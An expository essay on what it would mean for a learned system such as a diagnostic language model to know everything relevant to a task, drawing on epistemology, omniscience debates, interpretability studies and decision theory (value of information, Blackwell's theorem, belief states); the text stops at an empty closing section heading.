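# What it would mean for a learned system to know everything relevant to a task

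## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote out. The main kind today is the neural network, which includes the language models behind chatbots. People routinely talk about what these systems know, and the most ambitious claim is that a system knows everything relevant to its task. This is harder to define than it sounds. It seems more modest than omniscience, which philosophers usually define as knowing every true proposition.

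Suppose doctors at a hospital give a diagnostic model a patient's record and ask what the patient has, which test to order next, or which drug to avoid. Over five years they ask it many thousands of questions, covering every area of diagnosis, and every answer turns out to be right. Does the model know everything relevant to diagnosis?

Knowing everything relevant means more than having answered every question correctly. It also covers the questions that no doctor has asked yet. It seems to exclude luck too, and some of the model's correct answers must have been lucky, because the records lacked the one detail that would have settled the matter. And it excludes certain ways of being right. If the doctors learned that the model had been spotting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) from the ward name at the top of the record, they would stop saying that it knew who had sepsis, even though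 all its past answers were correct.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "The patient has pneumonia" and its German translation express the same proposition. Most philosophical work on knowledge concerns knowledge of propositions, or knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) also counts knowing whether and knowing who as knowledge of propositions, because a person knows who won an election by knowing the proposition that answers the question. A model that answers questions therefore seems, at first, to know propositions.

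Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing facts about it, though philosophers dispute how different it is. A medical student may memorize every step of an operation and still be unable to perform it. Language models show a similar split, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can write a correct program for solving a problem but fail to follow the steps it has just written when a user asks it to solve the problem itself. Engineers get around this by giving the program to an interpreter, a separate piece of software that carries out the steps. The model and interpreter together then have a skill that the model alone lacks, so any claim about what "the system" knows must specify what the system includes.

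The remaining kind of knowledge is acquaintance, or direct awareness of a person, place or quality. People can know Vancouver this way by living there, or the pain of a kidney stone by passing one. The diagnostic model has processed thousands of descriptions of that pain but has never had a kidney stone. It is not obvious whether diagnosis ever requires acquaintance, and most claims about what a model knows concern facts.

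Belief, in the sense that matters here, is close to having settled a question, which takes more than fairly high confidence. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who answers in a quiz on English history that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, yet he gets most such questions right, evidently because he once learned the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether he believes his answers and whether he knows them. The problem is harder for the diagnostic model, because it is unclear what inside a network would count as taking a proposition to be true.

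In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) offer a working definition in which a model believes a proposition when it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives. They also complain that researchers use the word "knowledge" loosely. In one common test, a model counts as knowing Germany's capital if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", though the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently.

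Justification is the support a belief needs to be more than a lucky guess. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. His belief was true, but it was not knowledge. Theories differ on what the missing support consists of, but on the usual understanding, the believer need not be able to argue for the belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though they could not defend that belief. So a model's ability or inability to give fluent reasons does not by itself show whether its answers have support.

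### Training, parameters and activations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, multiplies and adds them using a very large set of stored numbers called parameters, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, so the answers are worthless. Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. Each step runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. People don't choose the final parameter values or enter medical facts by hand.

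For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A network that learns to predict the next word of pharmacology textbooks well tends to learn a good deal of pharmacology, because knowing pharmacology makes those words easier to predict. This stage of training is called pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes as teaching a pure predictor of text to act as an assistant.

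After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, so they are the same for every patient. The activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between reading a record and giving an answer, change from patient to patient. The network computes them in a series of stages, or layers, each of which produces its own set. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined a fairly small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical cases. This model has roughly seven billion parameters and 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,584 numbers for every token of the text, even when the output is a single line.

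A model's activations can represent a good deal that never appears in its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found activity representing Texas partway through the computation. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento".

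For the hospital's model, "everything relevant" to a diagnosis includes both general medical knowledge and the facts about this morning's patient. Any general medical knowledge the model has is in its parameters. The facts about the patient were not in the training data, so they can reach the model only through the record, from which they enter its activations.

### Four claims in "the system knows it"

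Somebody who says that the model knows a certain fact may mean any of these:

1. The information is in the parameters.
2. The system can extract it when a case calls for it.
3. The system acts on it.
4. The system can report it.

One fact is enough to tell them apart. Clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, so a patient who takes both can suffer serious muscle damage. A hypothetical patient on both drugs comes in with aching muscles and dark urine.

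The information can sit in the parameters while the system fails to extract it. A model can correctly complete the sentence about simvastatin when given the textbook paragraph up to the last word, yet fail to mention the interaction when given the patient's list of medicines. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95 to 98 per cent of a set of Wikipedia facts when the prompt contained the passage leading up to them. When asked about the facts without that passage, and without extra reasoning before the answer, the same models could not reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent of them. The failure can be more severe in smaller models. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) reports that for 9 per cent of its questions, a classifier reading the model's activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although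 the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

Facts about the individual patient can also be lost between a model's activations and its answer. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen a set of medical cases, and it flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous ones. A simple classifier they trained on Qwen's activations did far better. Given one dangerous case and one harmless one, it scored the dangerous one higher about 98% of the time. But the classifier learned from physicians' verdicts, which Qwen didn't have. The result therefore shows that the information could be extracted from the activations, but not whether Qwen itself could have extracted it.

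A model can extract a relevant fact and still fail to act on it. In this case, the model identifies the interaction between the two drugs in its written reasoning, but its final recommendation is fluids and rest, with both prescriptions continued. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test of decisions in cancer care, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning and then failed to choose it in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items, depending on the model. Some of these failures might be seen as caution in a human doctor. Often the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but asked for more information before committing to it.

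An agent that knows the facts but fails to act on them can look exactly like one that failed to work them out. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer a hidden state, such as a shift in demand, and then act on it. To tell the two failures apart, it compares the agent with an ideal reasoner that has only the agent's own information. A comparison with an all-seeing rival would not separate them.

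A system can also act on information that it cannot report. Suppose the model withdraws clarithromycin from every patient on simvastatin, but when a doctor asks why, it cites the patient's kidneys. Something in the network is tracking the interaction between the drugs, but the explanation doesn't reflect it. Anthropic researchers found a real case of this after identifying a small set of activity patterns in Claude whose contents the model can put into words. While Claude was working on a Spanish passage, they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) allows for a similar mismatch in agents that have to decide whether a task needs an outside tool. One of its four categories is for cases where the stated judgement is wrong but the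 action is right.

The items on this list therefore do not form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. The cancer-care models reported the right step but did not act on it, while Claude acted on the right language but misreported it. An ordinary question-and-answer examination mainly tests extraction and report. A hospital that lets a model write prescriptions cares at least as much about action, and five years of answering questions perfectly would not establish how the model would act when prescribing.

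### "Everything", "relevant" and "know"

"Everything" could mean every truth of medicine, including those no one has discovered, or only the facts that settle the right answer for each patient. It could also mean whatever the available records support. For some patients, the records support two diseases about equally, so a system could use its evidence flawlessly and still be unable to name the right one. If knowing a fact also requires knowing its consequences, the amount a system must know grows very quickly. Fierro and colleagues, for example, ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

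Whether something is relevant depends on the task. A task consists of a set of possible situations, the actions or answers open to the system, and a score for each action in each situation. Whether an infection is bacterial or viral matters a great deal to a system that prescribes antibiotics, but a system that only sorts patients by urgency can ignore the difference when both infections would put the patient in the same queue. Fierro and colleagues point out that relevance is still ambiguous, because a fact can be relevant to another fact or to performing a task. The liver enzyme through which clarithromycin affects simvastatin is highly relevant to the interaction between the two drugs, but a model that only has to flag the pair could do so without knowing about the enzyme.

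What does "know" add to being right? Perhaps very little, and a hospital with five years of correct answers might reasonably say so. But the model that identified sepsis from the ward name gave the same answers over those five years as the one that used the blood results. Their answers would differ only once the hospital renamed its wards. Anyone who thinks that only one of the models knew which patients had sepsis has to explain how the two differed before then.

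## Omniscience as knowing every truth

On the most demanding reading, "everything" means every truth. Philosophers of religion have studied this kind of knowledge for centuries because they usually count omniscience among God's attributes, but their definitions would fit any knower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition: a being S is omniscient if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. S would know about the pneumonia in bed four, and also how many pigeons landed on the hospital roof in 1987. S would also know that it is omniscient, and so that its knowledge is complete.

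Philosophers usually hold that two seemingly stronger definitions are equivalent to the standard one. The first adds that S must know, of every false proposition, that it is false. The second adds that S must believe nothing false. If "the patient has malaria" is false, then "it is false that the patient has malaria" is true, so the standard definition already requires S to know it. The standard definition also rules out false beliefs, provided that nobody can believe the denial of something they know. S knows that the patient doesn't have malaria, so it can't also believe that she does.

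Assuming that a knower's beliefs are consistent is reasonable for an ideal knower but less safe for a learned system. A language model that gives Berlin as Germany's capital under one wording of a question and Hamburg under another may, in some sense, hold both beliefs. If so, a model could know every truth about a subject and still have false beliefs about it, so a definition of complete knowledge for such a model would have to rule out false beliefs separately.

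Omniscience also differs from infallibility, which is the inability to hold a false belief. An omniscient being might just happen to be right about everything. A being that could form no belief except that it exists would be infallible but would know almost nothing. The hospital model's five years of correct answers do not show that it could not have been wrong about the same patients.

Knowledge is occurrent when the knower has the proposition in mind, and dispositional when she knows it without thinking about it at the moment, as most people know their mother's birthday. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees all things at once. A learned system could hardly work that way, since most of its medical knowledge would have to stay in its parameters, available on demand, while it read any one record. The standard definition of omniscience allows knowledge to be dispositional. But because the consequences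 of truths are themselves truths, it also requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

Much of the literature is about whether anyone could act freely if God already knew what they would do. Some philosophers avoid the conflict by defining omniscience so that it doesn't require knowing free future actions. Other difficulties would arise even without knowledge of the future.

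### Whether there is a set of all truths

In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), Patrick Grim argued that nobody could know all the truths, because there is no set of all truths. He relied on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. For example, a set with three members has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set.

His proof supposes that a scheme assigns a different subset to each member and leaves no subset out. Let D be the subset of all members that don't belong to the subset assigned to them. The scheme must assign D to some member, d. If d belongs to D, then by definition it doesn't belong to its assigned subset, which is D. If d doesn't belong to D, it meets the condition for belonging. Both cases are contradictory, so no such scheme exists, and there are more subsets than members.

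Suppose there were a set T of all truths. Take any one truth, for example that aspirin slows clotting. For each subset of T, there is a separate truth, either that the aspirin truth belongs to that subset or that it doesn't. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T. But every set has more subsets than members, so there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the assumption that T contains them all. Grim assumed that what an omniscient being knows would form such a set, and concluded that there can be no omniscient being.

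Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who defends belief in God, answered Grim in a correspondence published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993). Plantinga is inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but he doesn't see why an omniscient being needs one. People can say that God knows every true proposition without first collecting the propositions into a set, just as they can say that every proposition is either true or not true.

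Grim replied that logicians explain "every" by reference to a set of things that the word ranges over, so a defender of omniscience needs another explanation. He also rebuilt the argument without sets, using only properties and relations. Plantinga then rejected the step that constructs D, which in the rebuilt argument assumes that there is always a property belonging to exactly those things that lack the property assigned to them. Plantinga found this assumption much less obvious than the claim that every proposition is true or not true. Grim objected that Plantinga had no general rule for which such steps to reject. He added that if D is not a genuine property, it is still a description of some kind, so the argument can start again with truths about descriptions.

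Plantinga's most interesting reply was that Grim's argument undermines itself. If Grim is right, no proposition is about all propositions. But that conclusion is itself about all propositions, so if it were true it would not exist, and the premises that lead to it have the same problem. Grim called this argument beautiful and admitted that he could not safely assert the conclusion. He preferred to make no general claim. Instead, whenever somebody proposes a particular set of truths or a particular omniscient being, he can show that something is missing from the set or from the being's knowledge. Plantinga replied that even these individual arguments have premises about all propositions.

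Plantinga and Grim ended their exchange without agreeing. Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga won decisively, while Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, rejects Grim's argument on the different ground that being a truth is not a proper sortal property, roughly one that sorts things into countable items. Plantinga seems right that one can speak of "every" truth without assuming a set of all truths. It is harder to say whether he gives a reason to reject the version of Grim's argument that doesn't use sets, or only refuses to accept its conclusion.

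A hospital can avoid this dispute by defining complete knowledge as knowing the answers to a finite list of questions, such as 20 yes-or-no questions about a patient. The 20 correct answers form an ordinary set with 1,048,576 subsets. There are truths about each subset, but the hospital's definition doesn't require the model to know them. Grim's argument works only against a definition that requires knowing every new truth generated in this way.

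The list needn't be short, either. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows roughly 10 to the power of 250 strings of up to 50 words. No one could check them all, but they are finite in number, and they include every question of that length that a doctor could ask with that vocabulary.

### Truths that an omniscient being could not know

Some sentences seem to express truths that an omniscient being, in particular, could not know. Take this one:

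*No omniscient being knows that this sentence is true.*

The sentence "No omniscient being knows that this sentence is true" cannot be false. If it were, some omniscient being would know that it is true, but nobody can know a falsehood. So the sentence is true, and no omniscient being knows that it is. An omniscient being would by definition know every truth, including this one, so there are no omniscient beings.

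The usual reply is that the sentence is meaningless, like the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which many philosophers think expresses no proposition. The comparison is weak because the liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether one calls it true or false, while someone who thinks there are no omniscient beings can call the sentence about omniscience true without contradiction. Self-reference doesn't make a sentence meaningless either, since "This sentence contains five words" is both meaningful and true. The only reason to call the sentence about omniscience meaningless seems to be that it threatens omniscience.

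The reply also fails against a slightly longer sentence:

*Either this sentence expresses no proposition, or no omniscient being knows that it is true.*

If the sentence expressed no proposition, its first half would be true, which would make the whole sentence true. But a sentence that expresses no proposition can't be true. So it must express one, and its first half is false. Whether the sentence is true then depends on its second half, which raises the original problem again.

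Another strategy is to accept that such sentences are true but treat them as exceptions, defining omniscience as knowing every other truth. The difficulty is that ordinary people can know the exceptions. Anyone who followed the reasoning above as far as "it can't be false" has worked out that the first sentence is true. An omniscient being couldn't even understand how a schoolchild might know more than it does here, because it would have to see that the sentence was true. The definition loses much of its point if a child can know something that an omniscient being can't.

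None of this affects the hospital's 20 questions, but it does affect the huge list of questions of up to 50 words, because that list contains "Will you answer no to this question?" Whether a system answers "yes" or "no", the other answer is the correct one.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the clinic phones the patients it flags. One forgetful patient comes only if somebody phones him. If the model predicts that he will miss his appointment, the clinic phones him and he comes. If it predicts that he will come, nobody phones and he doesn't. Either prediction turns out false, even if the model knows exactly how he behaves. The clinic can fix this by asking instead whether he would come without a call.

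### Knowing who and where one is

A finite list gives much less protection against another kind of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that Norman Kretzmann devised in 1966, in which a man named Jones is in the hospital with amnesia. He can know that he is in the hospital without believing that Jones is, since he has forgotten his name. If he were also confused about where he was, he could read in a newspaper that Jones is in the hospital without realizing that he himself is. So when Jones thinks "I am in the hospital", he seems to know something different from the proposition that Jones is in the hospital, and nobody else, including God, seems able to know what he knows.

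The best-known example is in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), where John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail gets thicker as he circles the counter, until he realizes that he is the shopper, stops, and rearranges the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

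Replacing "I" with a name or description leaves out part of the explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. The same goes for "the only bearded philosopher in the store". Words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when, are called indexicals, and Perry argued that they are essential to beliefs like this one. Two lost campers could mark all the same sentences in their guidebook as true and still disagree about where they were.

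In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagined two gods who know every true proposition. He treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. To learn a proposition is to rule out the worlds in which it is false, so the gods have ruled out every world except their own. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Since they have no propositions left to learn, Lewis concluded that they lack the ability to correctly ascribe properties to themselves, such as living on the tallest mountain.

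One objection is that the gods haven't ruled out every other world. Perhaps there is a second world exactly like theirs, except that the two gods have traded places, and neither god knows which of the two worlds is actual. Lewis replied that telling them wouldn't help, because a god who knew which world was actual still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he lived on.

Perry explained the shopper differently. On his view, as Keller (2025) sets out in *On Omnisubjectivity*, the shopper comes to believe a proposition about John Perry in a new, first-person way, and needn't learn a new proposition. This preserves the standard definition, because the two gods would then be omniscient without qualification. But it doesn't help the shopper, who could know every truth about the supermarket and still circle the counter.

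Philosophers dispute how far action depends on such beliefs. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent doesn't generally have to take account of the relation between "I" and the thing it refers to in order to act. For example, a heart monitor wired to one patient and one alarm can do its job without any information about which bed it is beside. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintained that there are some, at least in the sense he originally meant. Whether a learned system needs such beliefs often depends on whether its engineers have already fixed what its inputs and outputs are connected to.

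Suppose a hospital runs two copies of one model, A and B. Copy A controls a pump in room 1, where the patient needs 5 millilitres of a drug per hour. Copy B controls a pump in room 2, where the patient needs 10. Both copies receive the same file, which contains the two patients' records, their doses, and which copy controls which pump. Each copy can answer every question about the contents of the file. But neither copy has any information about whether it is A or B, and each has to choose a setting for its own pump.

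If the copies respond to the same input in the same way, they choose the same setting, and one patient gets the wrong dose. If each copy instead independently chooses 5 with probability *p* and 10 with probability 1 − *p*, copy A is right with probability *p* and copy B with probability 1 − *p*. On average, one of the two patients still gets the right dose, whatever the value of *p*. The probability that both do is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one in four. Adding the same information to both files wouldn't improve these figures, even if it included all of medical knowledge. Adding one line to each file that tells the copy its own letter would be enough to get both doses right.

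Time raises the same problem. Lewis described an insomniac who knows that he will lie awake all night on a certain date but wonders, at 3:49, what time it is. A model may know that a patient's doses are due at 6:00, 12:00 and 18:00 but not whether one is due now. It can get the current time, like the facts about a particular patient, only from its input.

A finite list of questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because the list can include questions that contain "I" or "now". "What dose does the patient in room 1 need?" has the same correct answer for every copy of the model, but the answer to "What should I set my pump to?" depends on which copy is asked, so the hospital would need two answer keys. The philosopher Edward Wierenga has proposed a definition of omniscience that similarly ties truths to perspectives, where a perspective is a particular individual at a particular time. An omniscient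 being must know what is true from every perspective, and must also know from its own perspective whatever is true there. Each copy of the model would therefore have to know that 5 is right for A and 10 is right for B, and copy A would also have to know that 5 is right for itself.

Wierenga's definition does not require God to know "I am in the hospital" in the way that Jones does. Keller thinks God's knowledge is still complete, just as it is complete without "I am the messy shopper", because God is not the messy shopper. Perry is, so his knowledge is incomplete without it. Copy A's knowledge would likewise be incomplete without the corresponding first-person knowledge about itself.

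### Narrower definitions

Other philosophers have responded to such difficulties by requiring less of an omniscient being. In his exchange with Grim, Plantinga suggested that omniscience is the greatest possible perfection in knowledge, and that knowing every truth is only one way to define that perfection. Grim pointed out that there may be no greatest degree of such perfection. Yujin Nagasawa proposes that God has the best consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence. God might then not know some truths, if knowing them would reduce his power or goodness. This proposal abandons the idea that omniscience concerns knowledge alone, and it offers little guidance for a system whose users care only about what it knows.

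Keller considers the formula that God knows everything God can know. This avoids all the difficulties above, but only because it excludes anything God can't know. As a definition of omniscience for other knowers, it is far too weak, because a creature that could know only its own name would count as omniscient once it learned that name.

Bruce Langtry gives a more careful definition, on which God is omniscient if, for every truth, either God knows it or no defect or limitation in his own cognitive capacities prevents him from knowing it. This separates the quality of a mind from the amount it knows, which is often useful when judging a doctor. But it also allows a being to be omniscient without knowing many truths, as long as the cause lies outside its own capacities. A diagnostic model that reasoned flawlessly would satisfy the definition even if the patient's record were blank.

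## What a system must know to do a given task as well as possible

Even a medical system that reasons flawlessly is of little use to a patient whose record is blank. A hospital wants its system to have the facts that bear on what to do, and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines precisely which facts those are.

Decision theorists turn a task into a decision problem by assigning a probability to each possible situation, or state. The best action has the highest average score, with each state weighted by its probability. A fact is relevant to the problem if learning it could change which action is best.

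### What a fact is worth

Suppose a fifth of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a serious illness, and the clinic's system has to decide whom to treat. Treatment helps the ill but has side effects for everyone, so the clinic scores the outcomes like this:

| | Patient is ill (probability 0.2) | Patient is well (probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 70 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 100 |

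If the system knows nothing about individual patients, it can treat everybody, which averages 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74, or nobody, which averages 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. Treating nobody is better. A system that always knew who was ill would treat only those patients and average 98. Perfect information about the illness therefore adds 18 points per patient.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of ill patients and negative for 80% of well ones. Among 1,000 patients, 180 of the 200 ill ones test positive, and so do 160 of the 800 well ones. If the system treats everyone who tests positive, the 180 treated ill patients score 90, the 160 treated well patients score 70, the 640 untreated well patients score 100, and the 20 untreated ill patients score 0. The average is 91.4, which is 11.4 points higher than without the test. If the pain of the test lowered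 each patient's score by 12 points, the clinic would do better without it.

With these scores, treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of illness is 25%. Information about the illness matters only if it can move a patient across that threshold. Suppose 60% of ill patients have a cough, as do 50% of well ones. A cough raises the probability of illness from 20% to 23%, and the absence of one lowers it to 17%. The cough is evidence of illness, but the system shouldn't treat in either case, so learning about it doesn't improve its decision. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, described a businessman who thinks the next presidential election is relevant to whether he should buy a property. The businessman then asks himself what he would do if either party won, and finds that he would buy in both cases.

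Facts that are useless individually can be useful together. Suppose headaches are as common as coughs, both among the ill and among the well, and that the two symptoms occur independently within each group. A headache alone, like a cough alone, would not change what the system should do. But a patient with both symptoms has a 26% chance of being ill, and the system should treat her. Nobody can therefore find everything relevant to a task by checking facts one at a time and discarding each one that makes no difference by itself.

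Relevance also depends on the scores. If the side effects were slightly milder, so that treating a well patient scored 75, the line would fall to about 22%, and the cough alone would justify treatment. If the task were to state the probability of illness as accurately as possible, the cough would matter whatever the side effects, because the best answer would change from 20% to 23% or 17%.

An ideal reasoner never does worse by learning something if learning it uses no resources, since it can always act as it would have without the information. Extra information may well make real systems worse, because their computing power is limited.

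### Summaries and comparisons

A system can keep everything relevant in its data without keeping all the data. Suppose the clinic runs the blood test three times on one patient, and the errors are independent. If two results are positive, the negative one is equally likely to have come first, second or third, whether the patient is ill or well. The order is therefore not evidence about the illness, and the system needs to record only the number of positives. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning that, given the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities in every state.

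In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell proved that someone who has only a sufficient statistic can do as well in any decision problem as someone who has all the data. The statistic he used records how probable the data would be in each state, relative to the other states. Anyone who knows these relative probabilities and the prior probability of each state can calculate how likely each state is given the data.

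A system that has only one task can discard even more. After three tests, the probability of illness is 96% with three positives, 39% with two, and under 2% with one or none. The clinic's system should prescribe the drug after two or three positives, so it needs to keep only whether at least two tests were positive. If the treatment were instead an operation that scored 0 whenever the patient turned out to be well, the system should operate only when the probability of illness was above about 53%, which would require three positives. A system that had kept only that one fact would know everything relevant to prescribing the drug, but not everything relevant to deciding whether to operate.

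Blackwell also asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible task. He called a source more informative if, whatever the actions and scores, its user can achieve anything that a user of the other source can. His theorem replaces a comparison across infinitely many tasks with a condition that can be checked once. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the modern version, in which one source is at least as good as another for every ideal decision-maker exactly when added randomness can turn its results into the other's.

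For example, suppose a clerk enters one blood-test result in ten the wrong way round, and the clinic's records are then right for 82% of the ill and 74% of the well. Anyone with the original results could produce equally bad records by flipping one in ten at random, and could then do whatever a user of the records would do. So the original results are at least as good for every task, which is the easy half of the theorem. The harder half is that if no amount of randomizing can turn one source into the other, the other source is better for some task. Blackwell proved this in 1951 only for problems with two states, such as ill and well. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general result that also covers sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

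Most pairs of sources have no overall winner. Suppose the clinic can replace the blood test with a scan that catches only 60% of the ill but clears 99% of the well. To get the blood test's false alarms down from 20% to 1% by ignoring positives at random, the clinic would have to ignore 19 out of 20, and would then catch under 5% of the ill. Trying to imitate the blood test by adding random positives to the scan fails in a similar way. By Blackwell's theorem, there must be tasks for which each is better:

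| | Worth of the blood test | Worth of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the drug | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Deciding whether to operate | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Likewise, if neither of two learned systems could reproduce what the other has found out about a patient, which one knows more depends on the task. Blackwell showed that if one of two sources is better for every task, it stays better when a clinic adds the same independent source to both.

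### Tasks that unfold over time

Most illnesses change from day to day, partly because of treatment. A system that manages a patient for a week therefore has to track a state that it can't see. An ideal reasoner would track it with a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything the reasoner has observed and done so far.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the update in two steps. The reasoner starts with a probability *b*(*s*) for each state *s*. When it takes an action *a*, it first predicts how the state will change:

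*predicted*(*s′*) = the sum over all *s* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

When it then makes an observation *o*, it adjusts each prediction according to how well the new state would explain what it saw:

*b′*(*s′*) = P(*o* | *s′*) × *predicted*(*s′*) / P(*o*)

Dividing by P(*o*), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection, and the system gives an antibiotic that clears 60% of such infections overnight. The predicted probability of infection in the morning is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. A positive result from a test as accurate as the clinic's blood test then raises the probability to 0.18 / 0.34, or 53%.

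The belief state works like a sufficient statistic for the whole history. A system that has it can discard the individual observations and still act as well as possible from then on. Knowing only the most probable state is often not enough. For example, after two positive blood tests out of three, a patient is probably well, but the system should still treat her. Zhu describes an exception from engineering, in which the state changes linearly, the costs are quadratic and the noise follows a bell curve. The best controller can then act as if its average estimate were the true state.

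*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example simple enough to work out by hand. In the zero-one-random process, a source emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. An observer knows this rule but not where the source is in the cycle, so each of the three phases has probability 1/3. Then the observer sees a 1.

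| Phase before the 1 | Probability | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about to emit 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | about to emit 1 |
| about to emit 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | about to emit the random bit |
| about to emit the random bit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | about to emit 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the observer now sees another 1, it can't have been the fixed 0, so it was the random bit. The observer is then certain of the phase and knows that the next symbol is 0.

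Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after a 1 then a 0, and after a 0 then a 1. But the chance that the symbol *after* next will be 1 is 50% at the start, 75% after 1 then 0, and zero after 0 then 1. An observer that kept only its prediction for the next symbol could not tell these three cases apart. So in tasks that unfold over time, a fact can be relevant without changing the best action now, as long as it could change the best action later.

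Shai and colleagues point out that a predictor has to work out both the rule behind the data and the source's current phase. A neural network can learn the rule during training, but it must infer the phase afresh for every new sequence. Similarly, the hospital's model can learn general medical knowledge during training, but it must infer the state of this morning's patient afresh. Shai and colleagues also found that they could read belief states out of the activations of small trained networks.

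### Two standards of completeness

A system at the clinic that knows everything relevant might average 98 or 91.4, depending on what "everything" means. Averaging 98 requires complete knowledge of the state, which means knowing which of the situations that matter to the task is the actual one. Averaging 91.4 requires only complete use of the evidence, which means holding exactly the probabilities that all the available evidence supports. The two standards coincide when the evidence shows which situation is the actual one, but medical evidence often doesn't show this.

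A system can use its evidence perfectly and still make many mistakes. With the blood test, the ideal system treats 160 healthy patients in every 1,000, nearly half of everyone it treats, and leaves 20 ill patients untreated. No system with the same evidence could score higher on average, however intelligent it was.

Even the number of mistakes is a poor guide. A system that used the scan instead of the blood test would make only 88 mistakes per 1,000 patients, but 80 of them would be failures to treat ill patients. A missed illness loses 90 points and a needless treatment loses 30, so the system's average score would be lower than with the blood test.

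The reverse can happen too. Suppose an observer of the zero-one-random process sees a single 1 and becomes certain that the random bit comes next. It is right about the phase two times out of three, but its evidence doesn't justify certainty.

If the clinic's system averages 85 with the blood test, 6.4 of the missing points come from its poor use of the results, and a better model could recover them. The other 6.6 come from the limits of the test, so improving the model would not recover them.

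Both standards are a little less definite than they appear from these figures. Whether an observer has complete knowledge of the state depends on what counts as part of the state. An observer who knows the phase of the zero-one-random process will still guess wrong on half of the random bits, or about 100 times in 600 symbols. That observer knows the state completely if the state is just the phase, but not if it includes the value of a bit that the source hasn't emitted yet.

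What counts as using the evidence completely depends on the starting probabilities. At another clinic, where only 5% of such patients are ill, a positive blood test would mean a 19% chance of illness, and the system shouldn't treat the patient. Making the right decision therefore requires knowing which kind of clinic it is. When the evidence doesn't settle the starting probabilities, two careful reasoners may end up with different belief states, and it is hard to say which has used the evidence completely.

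### Where the list of relevant facts comes from

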